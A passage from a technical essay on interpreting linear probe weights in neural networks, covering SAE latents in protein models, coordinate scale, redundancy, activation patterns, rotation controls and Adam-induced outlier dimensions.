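A dense embedding can hold fitness information in a few directions even when its top-5% share is low. In *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used partial least squares to look for directions in ESM-style embeddings that vary together with fitness. Each direction is a weighted combination of all the coordinates. Accuracy levelled off after 5 to 10 directions, and eight directions did slightly better than the full set of 1,280 coordinates, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.804 against 0.763. The top-5% share cannot detect this compact form because the directions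 do not line up with single coordinates.

### Latents that never fire

The simplest alternative explanation for the SAE's excess is that many of its weights are exactly zero. Ridge regression gives zero weight to any latent whose average activation is the same in every training variant, including one that is always inactive, because the probe's constant term absorbs any constant contribution. If the other weights were Gaussian, about 37% of the latents, or 1,500, would need zero weight for zeros alone to raise the share to 38%.

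That is plausible because all the variants in an assay are copies of one protein with a few changes, while the SAE was trained on many of the protein's relatives. Latents that represent features of distant relatives may never activate on the variants. The limit of 128 active latents per position doesn't determine how many never activate, because different positions can use different latents.

Some latents may also be "dead", meaning they never fire. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that dead latents are much more common in some protein models than in language models. The cause is a few activation dimensions with large values that hardly change between inputs. Before training, each latent has random encoder weights, so these nearly constant values push roughly half the latents below zero on every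 input. Other latents stay above zero but never rank among the k largest, because the same latents always have larger values. Training corrects this slowly, if at all.

In layer 24 of ESM3, a successor to ESM2, about 75% of SAE latents were dead at the end of ordinary training. Adding a loss term to revive dead latents reduced this to about 25%, and subtracting the average activation first brought it close to zero. If the remaining weights were Gaussian, the top-5% share would be 34% with 25% zeros and 65% with 75% zeros. The ESM3 rates may not hold for SAEs trained on ESM2 and a single protein family, but they show that there could easily be enough unused latents to affect the top-5% share.

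If more than 37% of the latents turned out to have zero weight, the conclusion would reverse. The weights on the latents that vary would then be spread more evenly than Gaussian weights, despite the high overall share.

### Does concentration explain the accuracy?

Even if the excess is real, it may not explain why the SAE probes predict well. A model with few adjustable weights is less prone to overfitting because it has fewer ways to fit the training data. In this study all 4,096 weights were adjustable, and the penalty did not force any of them to zero. The concentration emerged from the fit, so it doesn't limit overfitting the way a cap on the number of weights would.

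If the SAE's main advantage were protection from overfitting, it should help most with the fewest training examples. The four harder splits don't show this pattern. The SAE probe beat the embedding probe in 13 of 24 comparisons when trained on 8 variants, 16 when trained on 24, 18 when trained on 96 and 14 when trained on 384. This is a weak test because probes trained on 8 variants are so inaccurate that chance decides many of the comparisons.

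According to the shares in the text, the logit probes are more concentrated than the embedding probes, yet they performed worse in 65 of 96 comparisons, so concentration alone clearly does not produce accuracy. But the logits are poor evidence either way. With only 33 weights, the top 5% could mean one weight or two, which changes the baseline, and the paper doesn't specify the rounding. The three-point gap in concentration between the logits and the embedding is also smaller than the standard error of the logit average, and it reverses in the caption. The logit probes may do worse because 33 averaged numbers hold less information about a protein than 1,280.

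The averaging step suggests a different reason for the SAE's success. A variant differs from the wild type at only a few positions, so its average embedding mostly reflects what all the variants share. Ma and colleagues found that, over ten assays, a ridge regression on averaged embeddings reached a mean correlation of 0.574, while one on the change in the embedding at the mutated position reached 0.763.

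The SAE may recover some of this loss because it selects the active latents at each position before the averaging. Suppose a latent fires only when its input exceeds 1. Inputs of 0 and 2 at two positions activate it once, while inputs of 1 and 1 never activate it, although both pairs average 1. A probe on SAE latents can distinguish these cases, unlike a probe on the averaged embedding. The SAE probe would then have better information, whether or not its weights are concentrated.

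### Controls that would decide

Three further calculations would separate these explanations, and the released models make all of them possible.

The share should be recalculated over only the active latents, meaning those whose average activation differs between training variants, and compared with the share for Gaussian vectors with the same number of entries. If the share fell from 38% to about 28%, zeros would account for the whole excess. If it stayed well above 28%, some of the active latents would have unusually large weights.

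Even then, the large weights might have nothing to do with fitness, because latents that vary a lot between variants can get large weights whatever the labels are. A *shuffled-label* control tests for this by reassigning the fitness scores to the variants at random and refitting the probe many times, with the same activations, number of variants and penalty. If the shuffled probes also have a share near 38%, the concentration comes from the SAE's activations. Only the part of the share above the shuffled average can count as evidence about where fitness is encoded. Ma and colleagues used the same kind of control for prediction and found that directions learned from shuffled labels still gave a correlation of 0.485, compared with 0.804 for the real ones, so the choice of directions doesn't account for the whole 0.804.

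Finally, the study should report the shares separately for each of the 24 combinations of assay and training size. With 8 training variants, the weights depend heavily on which 8 were drawn, and if the validation set is taken from the same 8, a single variant determines the strength of the penalty. Averaging over all four sizes mixes these probes with far more stable ones trained on 384 variants. Separate figures would also allow a direct test of the explanation, which predicts that the SAE probe should beat the embedding probe by the widest margin where the SAE probe's weights are most concentrated.

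## Why a large weight need not mark an important dimension

A shuffled-label control can show that a probe's large weights depend on the labels, but not that the coordinates with those weights carry the concept. Training chooses all the weights together, so the best value for one depends on the others. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warned that choosing dimensions by weight is "sensitive to feature collinearity, variance and regularization". Variance matters because a coordinate with small activations needs a large weight to have any effect. When coordinates are collinear, meaning correlated, ridge regression divides the weight among those that carry the same signal. A coordinate with no signal can also get a large weight because it cancels noise in other coordinates.

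### Scale

A coordinate's contribution to the probe's output is its weight times its activation. Suppose coordinate A has a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 0.1, while coordinate B has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 5. A's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and B's has a standard deviation of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so their variances are 1 and 0.25.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
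| Standard deviation of the activation | 10 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 0.1 | 5 |
| Share of the squared weight | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| Share of the summed contribution variance | 80% | 20% |

Multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 and dividing its weight by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the size of a raw weight depends partly on arbitrary units. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Navigating Neural Space* with simulated two-dimensional activations in which only the horizontal coordinate carried the concept. When they multiplied that coordinate by 1,000, its weight shrank in proportion and the weight vector turned away from the concept's true direction. They note that researchers commonly skip normalisation when they train such probes on image classifiers.

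A ridge penalty complicates the relationship. Take a coordinate that is uncorrelated with the others, has standard deviation σ and has correlation r with the labels. If the labels have a standard deviation of 1 and there are N training examples, its ridge weight is

w = rσ / (σ² + λ/N).

Without a penalty, equally useful coordinates with standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 10 get weights of 10r, r and 0.1r. With λ/N = 1, the weights are 0.099r, 0.5r and 0.099r. The penalty discourages large weights, so a coordinate with very small activations gets a small weight and contributes almost nothing.

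Unequal coordinate scales can also raise the top-5% share on their own, as pooling probes of different scales does. Suppose a probe is trained without a penalty, and its weights would be Gaussian if all coordinates had the same scale. If half of the coordinates instead have a tenth of the others' standard deviation, the share is about 43%. This may explain a result in *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025). In ResNet-50, probe weights roughly followed a Gaussian distribution for activations before a ReLU and the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution for activations after it. A ReLU leaves some neurons active on most images and others on very few, so their scales can differ widely.

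One common remedy is to standardise the activations before training, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Another is to multiply each fitted weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and compute the share from w_jσ_j. The two give the same result without a penalty but differ with ridge, because standardising first changes how heavily each weight is penalised.

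Neither remedy works well for coordinates that are rarely active, such as many SAE latents. If a latent equals 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, and its weight is 10, its contribution variance is only about 0.1, less than half of B's. But when the latent is active, it adds 10 to the score, which probably decides the prediction.

Adding up the separate contribution variances also ignores correlations. The variance of the whole output is

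Var(w·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, which many papers write as Σ. The terms with i = j are the contribution variances w_j²σ_j². The rest are covariance terms, and each of them belongs to a pair of coordinates.

In the example, if A and B have a correlation of −0.8, the covariance terms add up to 2 × (−0.8) × 1 × 0.5 = −0.8, so the output variance is 0.45 instead of 1.25. If each coordinate is given half of the covariance, A's share is 0.6 and B's is −0.15, or 133% and −33% of the total. Removing B would raise the output variance from 0.45 to 1. No percentage describes B's importance well in this case, so contribution variances are safest to use when the correlations are weak.

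### Redundant coordinates

Suppose the correct score for a concept is s + t, where s and t are independent signals with variance 1. Ten coordinates are exact copies of s, and one coordinate equals t. The ten copies affect the predictions only through the sum of their weights, which should be 1. Ridge regression divides that sum evenly, with 1/10 on each copy, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares.

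Each of m copies gets a weight of 1/m, so their squared weights add up to m × (1/m)² = 1/m. With a light penalty, the ten copies of s have a total squared weight of 0.1, and the coordinate that carries t has a squared weight of 1. The t coordinate therefore has 91% of the total squared weight, even though s and t matter equally.

Standardising doesn't help, since all eleven coordinates already have the same scale. Using the contribution variances leads to the same error, because they total only 0.1 for the copies of s and leave out the 0.9 in the covariance terms between them. Adding the ten contributions before taking the variance gives the correct value of 1, but the analyst must first know which coordinates belong together.

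Lasso's penalty, by contrast, is the same for every non-negative split of the ten weights that adds up to 1, so with exact copies there is no unique solution. Real coordinates are at most near-copies, and lasso tends to keep whichever one best fits the training sample, which may be a different copy in another sample. A lasso probe might have just two non-zero weights, one for s and one for t, which makes s look localised when ten coordinates carry it, whereas ridge makes s look faint and spread out. Redundancy also complicates removal experiments, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction from the activations does not remove the information the probe used.

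### Noise cancellation

Suppose one coordinate is a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + n, and another is only the noise, x₂ = n. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so the perfect probe has weights (1, −1). Half of its squared weight is on x₂, which holds no information about s.

The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). There, the coordinates are sensors that record brain activity, and the noise could be a heartbeat. In a language model, n could be any feature unrelated to the concept, such as the length of the passage. If x₂ recorded the noise at a tenth of the scale, its weight would be −10 and would account for 99% of the total squared weight.

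Correcting for scale only partly solves this problem. If s has variance 1 and n has variance 4, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ have variances 5 and 4, so x₂ still accounts for 44% of the sum of these variances even though it contains no signal.

The weight on x₂ shrinks if x₂ also has noise of its own. With x₂ = n + e, where e is independent of everything else, the best weights are proportional to (Var(n) + Var(e), −Var(n)). If n and e have equal variance, the weight on x₂ is half the size of the weight on x₁ and makes up 20% of the total squared weight. Severe cases therefore occur only when the second coordinate tracks n closely.

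The larger weight can also be the misleading one. Haufe and colleagues describe two classes whose averages differ by 3 in x₁ and not at all in x₂. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so x₂ holds 80% of the squared weight. When x₁ is above its class average, x₂ tends to be below its own, so adding 2x₂ to x₁ cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The correlation with the class label rises from 0.83 for x₁ alone to 0.92 for the combination, although x₂ alone has a correlation of 0.04 in their sample.

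### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model, or decoder, calculates the signal from the measurements, as a linear probe does. A forward model describes how the signal appears in the measurements:

x = a·s + ε,

where ε is everything else. The vector a is the activation pattern. Its entries show how strongly, and with which sign, each coordinate reflects the signal.

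They proved that every linear decoder has exactly one corresponding forward model in which the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the decoder's output. For a probe with one output,

a = Cw / Var(w·x),

so the pattern is proportional to Cw. Each entry is the slope in a simple regression of that coordinate on the probe's output. For the cancellation example, with variances of 1 for s and 4 for n,

C = [[5, 4], [4, 4]] and w = (1, −1), so Cw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0).

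The output variance is 1, so a = (1, 0), which correctly indicates that only x₁ carries the signal. The pattern for the classifier with weights (1, 2) is also proportional to (1, 0). Weights and patterns point in the same direction if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is rarely true of activations.

The pattern also depends on the scale of the coordinates. In the example with A and B, if the two are uncorrelated, Cw is (10, 0.05), and A accounts for more than 99.99% of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing each entry by the standard deviations of its coordinate and the output gives the correlation between them, which is 0.89 for A and 0.45 for B. The squared correlations are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the shares of contribution variance.

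Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels. The signal appeared in two corners of an 8-by-8 grid, and a stronger distracting source overlapped with it in one of those corners. They measured how well each vector correlated with the signal's true pattern.

| Vector | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
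| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, squared (L2) penalty | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from these weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three weight vectors had large values in a corner that held only the distractor. These values were stable across repetitions, so a significance test would not have ruled them out. The L1 result matters for sparse probes because a sparse weight vector doesn't imply a sparse pattern. A probe may need only a few non-zero weights to extract a signal that appears in many coordinates, and it may need many to isolate a signal that appears in only one.

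For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each coordinate and the label. For a yes-or-no concept, this makes it proportional to the difference between the two classes' average activations, which can be computed without a probe.

Pahde and colleagues compared weights with patterns in image classifiers. They inserted known concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and took the resulting change in activations as the true concept direction. In every convolutional layer of the VGG16 classifier, the pattern was closer to this direction than the weights were, but the weights separated the classes better. Some of the neurons with the largest weights responded to things other than the timestamp. Scaling the activations brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the patterns were still closer. The test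 favours patterns somewhat, because both the pattern and the "true" direction are differences between activations with and without the concept.

### When the pattern misleads

A pattern includes every coordinate that varies with the concept, even one that represents something else. Suppose x₁ equals the concept s and x₂ equals another feature g, where s and g each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The perfect probe has weights (1, 0), but its pattern is (1, 0.8). The weights identify the right coordinate, while the pattern adds one that is only correlated with the concept. If s were "is in French" and g were "contains accented letters", the pattern would mix the two. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts from pattern vectors and tries to separate correlated concepts.

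An inaccurate probe also produces an inaccurate pattern. If the cancellation probe's weights were (1, −0.5) after training, its output would still contain half the noise, and Cw would be (3, 2). The coordinate without the signal would then have a pattern entry two-thirds as large as the signal coordinate's. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a decoder's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

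Even when the probe is accurate, a coordinate with large activations can have a high covariance with the label despite a weak correlation. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.05 with the label has a covariance of 5, while one with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 has a covariance of 0.9. Acharya and colleagues note that transformers have a few such "outlier" dimensions with disproportionately large variance. Correlations avoid this problem but understate coordinates where a real signal is mixed with strong noise. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, correlations with the label matched the true pattern at 0.87, better than any of the weight vectors but worse than covariances.

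Signs also need careful interpretation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the magnitudes of its patterns, on the grounds that class labels, the penalty and correlations between sources can all affect the signs.

Finally, a pattern entry of zero doesn't mean that the probe can do without the coordinate, because the pattern describes where the extracted quantity shows up, while the weights describe how to extract the concept. In the cancellation example, removing x₂ lowers the probe's correlation with the signal from 1 to 0.45.

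### Ranking neurons by weight

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, tested how well probe weights rank neurons. They trained linear probes to predict grammatical and semantic labels for words from the activations of a translation model and a language model, both recurrent networks rather than transformers. To deal with redundancy, they used an elastic net, which combines the L1 penalty with a squared penalty that keeps groups of correlated neurons together.

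They ranked the neurons by absolute weight and kept only the top or bottom 10%. In one version they set the other neurons to zero without changing the probe, and in the other they trained a new probe on the selected neurons. The table gives the percentage of words that the probe labeled with the correct part of speech.

| Model and language | All neurons | Top 10%, old probe | Bottom 10%, old probe | Top 10%, new probe | Bottom 10%, new probe |
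|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, French | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| Language model, English | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Language model, German | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

The top neurons always did better, so the ranking is informative. But the neurons with the smallest weights also carry information, even though the old probe relied little on them while better neurons were available. In the English translation model, retraining raises their accuracy from 15.8% to 80.6%. Averaged over all the properties tested, the new probes on the top 10% of neurons beat those on the bottom 10% by 12.8 percentage points in the translation model and 25.5 in the language model.

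These accuracies may partly reflect information about which word is present. A rule that gives every English word its most common part of speech scores 91.6%, more than the new probe scores with the top 10% of neurons. The neurons with small weights may therefore help identify words without representing grammar itself.

Dalvi and colleagues also measured weight concentration by counting how many neurons it took to reach 25% of the total weight for each label. They described nouns and verbs, which needed several dozen neurons, as distributed, and the full stop (fewer than ten) and the names of months (only a couple) as focused. If "total weight" means the sum of the magnitudes, Gaussian weights would require about 190 of the model's 2,000 neurons, so even the "distributed" labels are more concentrated than the Gaussian baseline. The L1 penalty probably accounts for some of this.

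Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking the 768 dimensions of a multilingual version of BERT:

- by the absolute weights of a linear probe, following Dalvi and colleagues;
- by the method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, which models the activations for each label as a Gaussian distribution and repeatedly adds the dimension that most improves prediction;
- by the difference between the average activations for each label, which needs no probe.

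For a concept with two labels, ranking dimensions by mean difference gives the same order as ranking them by the activation pattern of a least-squares probe. Comparing the weight ranking with the mean-difference ranking therefore also compares weights with activation patterns.

Earlier studies usually judged a ranking of dimensions by the accuracy of the same probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. They included reversed and random rankings as controls.

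In almost half of the combinations, all three rankings beat the random order, which beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the linear classifier with its own best neurons. For other attributes, the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian one, because the activations were far from Gaussian. High accuracy from the top-ranked neurons therefore isn't enough to validate a ranking.

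When rankings were compared using the same classifier, the weight ranking was not the best for small sets of neurons. Even the linear classifier did better with the first few neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with the first few from its own weights, though its own ranking became better as the number of neurons grew. This could be because several neurons with large weights repeat the same information, whereas a method that adds one neuron at a time takes account of those it has already selected.

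The mean-difference ranking usually predicted less well than the other two, but it was the most consistent across languages. For grammatical number, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons in one layer, compared with 13 expected by chance. This fits the simulations by Haufe and colleagues, in which patterns varied less than weights between datasets. According to Antverg and Belinkov's interventions, the model also used more of the neurons selected by the mean-difference ranking than of those selected by the other two.

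### Recent tests of high-weight units

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a probe's weights can largely reflect features that accompany a concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, they trained a probe on ResNet-50 and collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe with these images as its positive examples. The second probes still identified the objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two weight vectors was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". A large weight in a horse probe may therefore belong to a neuron that responds to fields or fences. Patterns have the same weakness if horses and fields usually appear together.

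Other tests compare probe weights with the effect of changing the activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that moving activations one unit along a selected SAE latent's direction had an effect only a few percent as large as the latent's probe coefficient. The coefficient also changed with the set of other scores given to the probe, as expected if weights depend on correlated coordinates.

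Tiwari and colleagues found a mismatch between a truth probe and the model's answers, which may partly arise because their ranking of SAE latents ignores the scale of the latents' activations. They ranked latents by |w·dᵢ|, the alignment between the probe's weights w and the latent's direction dᵢ. But each latent adds its activation times w·dᵢ to the probe's score, so a closely aligned latent can rank near the top even if it hardly ever fires.

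*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) avoids this problem by tracing which earlier features affect a probe's score and which affect the model's output. For toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, removing the features that affected only the probe changed none of the model's outputs, while removing those that affected only the output changed all of them. The truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, so its result is weak evidence about good probes.

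*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if it has a large probe weight but changing the activations along it has almost no effect on the network's output. The paper measures weight along the activations' principal components, which are directions ordered by variance, and finds that probes trained without a penalty favour features for which interventions don't have the expected effect. Principal components are uncorrelated in the data used to compute them, so redundancy and noise cancellation between coordinates cannot fully explain why unimportant directions get large weights.

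A large weight inside a network need not be important either. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied individual connection weights, which they call neurons, rather than probe weights. The largest 10% by magnitude overlapped by at most about 25% with the 10% whose removal most affected accuracy, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some ways of altering the largest 10% lowered accuracy by 45 to 80%, against 3 to 7% for random weights, but about a third of these large weights had minimal impact. When the largest 10% were removed and the network was retrained, accuracy stayed 10 to 20% below its original level. Nearly all of this lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the network recovered almost fully from losing the other large weights.

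## How the choice of coordinates decides the answer

A researcher can write the same activations in different coordinates without losing information. For example, if a vector has two entries, x₁ and x₂, the pair (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 describes it equally well. A ridge probe trained on the new entries makes the same predictions as one trained on the old entries, but its weights are different. With many coordinates, a suitable change of this kind can make the top-5% share of the weights anything from 5% to 100%.

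### Rotating the activations

An orthogonal matrix Q is one for which QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Q rotates a vector, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. Suppose a probe has weights w, and every activation vector x becomes Qx. The weights Qw then give the same score as before:

(Qw)·(Qx) = wᵀQᵀQx = w·x.

The ridge penalty also stays the same, because the sum of squared weights is the squared length of w:

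‖Qw‖² = wᵀQᵀQw = ‖w‖².

Every weight vector in the old coordinates therefore has a partner in the new ones with the same training error and the same penalty. The partner of the best vector must itself be the best, and ridge regression has only one best vector. The formula for the ridge weights confirms this. If the rows of X are the centred training vectors and y holds the labels, the weights are

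w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Rotation turns X into XQᵀ, and the ridge regression formula then gives Q(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is Qw. The two probes give the same output on every input.

The argument also covers logistic regression with a squared penalty, but not lasso. Lasso penalises the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which rises from 1 to 1.41 when a 45-degree rotation turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). It therefore favours directions that lie along an axis, and its predictions can change when the axes do. The training algorithm can also make the result depend on the axes. *Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, points out that the updates in gradient descent rotate exactly with the coordinates, while those in Adam do not. A probe trained with Adam for a limited number of steps may therefore end up somewhat different after a rotation.

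If Q is random, Qw is a random direction with the same length as w, so its top-5% share is about 28% regardless of w's share. In the earlier example, ten weights of magnitude 3 and 990 of magnitude 0.3 gave a share of 52%. After a random rotation, the 1,000 weights look like Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.42, with no trace of the ten large ones.

A deliberately chosen Q can instead concentrate all the weight in one coordinate. If its first row is w/‖w‖ and its other rows are perpendicular to w, then Qw has a single non-zero entry and the share is 100%. For w = (0.6, 0.8), the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turn the weights into (1, 0). Another choice of Q makes all the magnitudes equal, which lowers the share to 5%.

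How concentrated a probe's weights are therefore depends on both its direction and the coordinate system. An analyst who picks the axes after training the probe can make the largest weights' share 100% for any concept, even with shuffled labels. A high share is informative only if there is an independent reason to use those coordinates, for example because the model's architecture treats them separately or because they came from a method that didn't use the labels.

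### The random-rotation control

The same argument provides a control for whether a probe's weights line up with the axes. It takes four steps:

1. Draw a d × d matrix of independent Gaussian numbers and make its columns perpendicular and of length 1, which gives a random orthogonal matrix.
2. Multiply every activation vector by this matrix.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the rotated vectors, with the same labels, preprocessing and penalty.
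4. Repeat with new random matrices and compare the original share with the resulting range.

Rotating the raw activations by Q changes a ridge probe's weights from w to Qw. The control therefore gives the same result as the Gaussian simulation described earlier, so there is no need to rotate the activations or train a second probe.

Retraining is necessary when a step of the analysis depends on the axes. Standardising does, because the rotated coordinates have different standard deviations from the original ones, and the baseline can then be well above 28%. Suppose one direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the activations and is unrelated to the probe's direction. After a random rotation, each coordinate receives a random amount of the dominant direction, so its standard deviation is proportional to the magnitude of a Gaussian draw. Its weight is a separate Gaussian draw. The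 weight times the standard deviation therefore behaves like the product of two independent Gaussians, which has much heavier tails than either one, and the top-5% share rises to 51%.

Without a penalty, these products are also the weights of a probe trained on standardised activations. A share of 45% could then lie below the rotation baseline, even though it is far above 28%. If the variance is spread evenly over many directions, the rotated coordinates have nearly equal standard deviations and the baseline returns to 28%. Real activations can fall anywhere between these cases.

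Rotating the activations discards the original axes but keeps the concept, so it tests whether the sparsity of a probe's weights depends on those axes. The shuffled-label control tests whether the sparsity depends on the concept, because only the labels change. A probe can pass the rotation control and fail the shuffled-label control if a few coordinates get large weights whatever the labels are, which can happen when those coordinates have unusual scales.

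### Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis, so rotating it and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match should not change the model's output. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tested this on a 200-million-parameter model with a normalisation step that treats all coordinates alike. Random rotations changed the model's loss very little from its baseline of about 3.02.

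If features lie in directions unrelated to the axes, large values should spread over many coordinates. In practice, a few coordinates have much larger activations than the rest. The same paper defined an outlier as an activation above 6 in magnitude and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer had outliers. The number of these dimensions grew with depth. The paper also measured the kurtosis of each token's activation vector, which needs no threshold and should be about 3 if the coordinates have no special status. The kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it almost exactly to 3.

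The suspected cause is Adam's separate rescaling of each dimension. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square, and changes the parameter by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where η sets the step size and ε is a small constant. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for all parameters, however large their gradients are. Suppose the first gradient is (1, 0). Adam then takes a step of length η along the first axis. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71), and Adam takes a step of η along both axes, with a total length of 1.41η. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the same step in either coordinate system, because its step is a fixed multiple of the gradient.

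Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, even though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They concluded that Adam causes the outlier dimensions.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, confirmed the large difference between optimisers but found that other factors also matter. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, some with OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that computes its averages in randomly rotated coordinates. They also varied the softmax and the normalisation step. The standard softmax makes each attention head's weights on earlier tokens add up to 1, while their modified version lets a head give little weight to every token. The normalisation step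 in most models has a separate learned scale for each coordinate.

| Optimiser | Softmax | Normalisation | Average kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | one shared scale | 140 |
| RMSProp (similar to Adam) | modified | one shared scale | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | modified | one shared scale | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | modified | one shared scale | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | one shared scale | 3.0 |
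| OrthoAdam | ordinary | one shared scale | 323 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | a scale per coordinate (RMSNorm) | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | a scale per coordinate (LayerNorm) | 188 |

The last three rows show that replacing Adam isn't enough if another part of the model still favours the axes. With the ordinary softmax, much of the remaining effect in GPT-2 came from the first token of each text. In a longer training run with a model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone cut the kurtosis of the other tokens from 142 to 20, but the first token's fell only from 515 to 446. In a Llama 2 model of similar size, OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference for any token. These experiments suggest that adaptive optimisers are a main cause of outlier dimensions but don't fully explain all of them.

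*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared nine optimisers on a small matrix-recovery problem. It found that the behaviour of Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and signum depends on the coordinate system, while that of gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with a single shared scale does not. A language model trained with a newer optimiser such as Muon might therefore have weaker outlier dimensions than one trained with Adam, though the matrix problem can't establish that.

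### How outliers change raw weights

Outliers affect a probe only if they vary between inputs. The penalty then determines whether their weights are unusually small or unusually large.

Take 1,280 uncorrelated coordinates, of which 40 have a standard deviation of 20 and the others a standard deviation of 1. Suppose their correlations with the label are Gaussian draws from the same distribution, so that the outliers carry no more information than the others on average. The formula for ridge weights given earlier, w = rσ/(σ² + λ/N), then leads to these shares:

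| Penalty λ/N | Typical outlier weight relative to the others | Top-5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 29% |
| 100 | 4 | 47% |
| Far above 400 | 20 | 94% |

The outliers' share of the sum of squared weights rises from almost nothing without a penalty to most of the total with a strong one. If the coordinates are standardised first, their share is 28% at every penalty.

A random rotation would also lower the 94% to 28%, so the weights do line up with the axes, but they would do so even if the labels were shuffled. Because there are more outliers in deeper layers, the raw share could also rise from layer to layer without any change in how the model encodes the concept. Tsui and colleagues found a share of about 28% for the protein model's embedding, which shows no sign of this outlier effect.

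### Neurons, SAE latents and logits

MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and rotating the activations before it gives a different result from rotating them after. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation then gives (0.71, 0.71). If the rotation comes first, it turns (1, −1) into (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Many current models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of them passed through a smooth nonlinearity called SiLU. This product is also computed separately for each neuron, so the basis is still privileged.

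Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical model but not among its neurons, partly because interference everywhere would add too much noise. If that is right, probes trained on neurons should often have more concentrated weights than probes trained on residual-stream coordinates. Raw neuron weights still need the same corrections for scale as raw residual-stream weights.

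SAE latents are coordinates trained so that few are active on each input. The training doesn't use the probe's labels, so a concentrated probe on SAE latents is more informative than one on axes chosen to fit the probe. But the sparsity objective alone produces rarely active latents, dead latents and unequal scales, and these account for part of any concentration in the probe's weights.

The SAE's decoder makes it possible to compare the two representations directly. Because the reconstruction is x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre, a probe with weights v on the reconstructed residual stream gives the score

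v·x̂ = (W_decᵀv)·z + v·b_pre.

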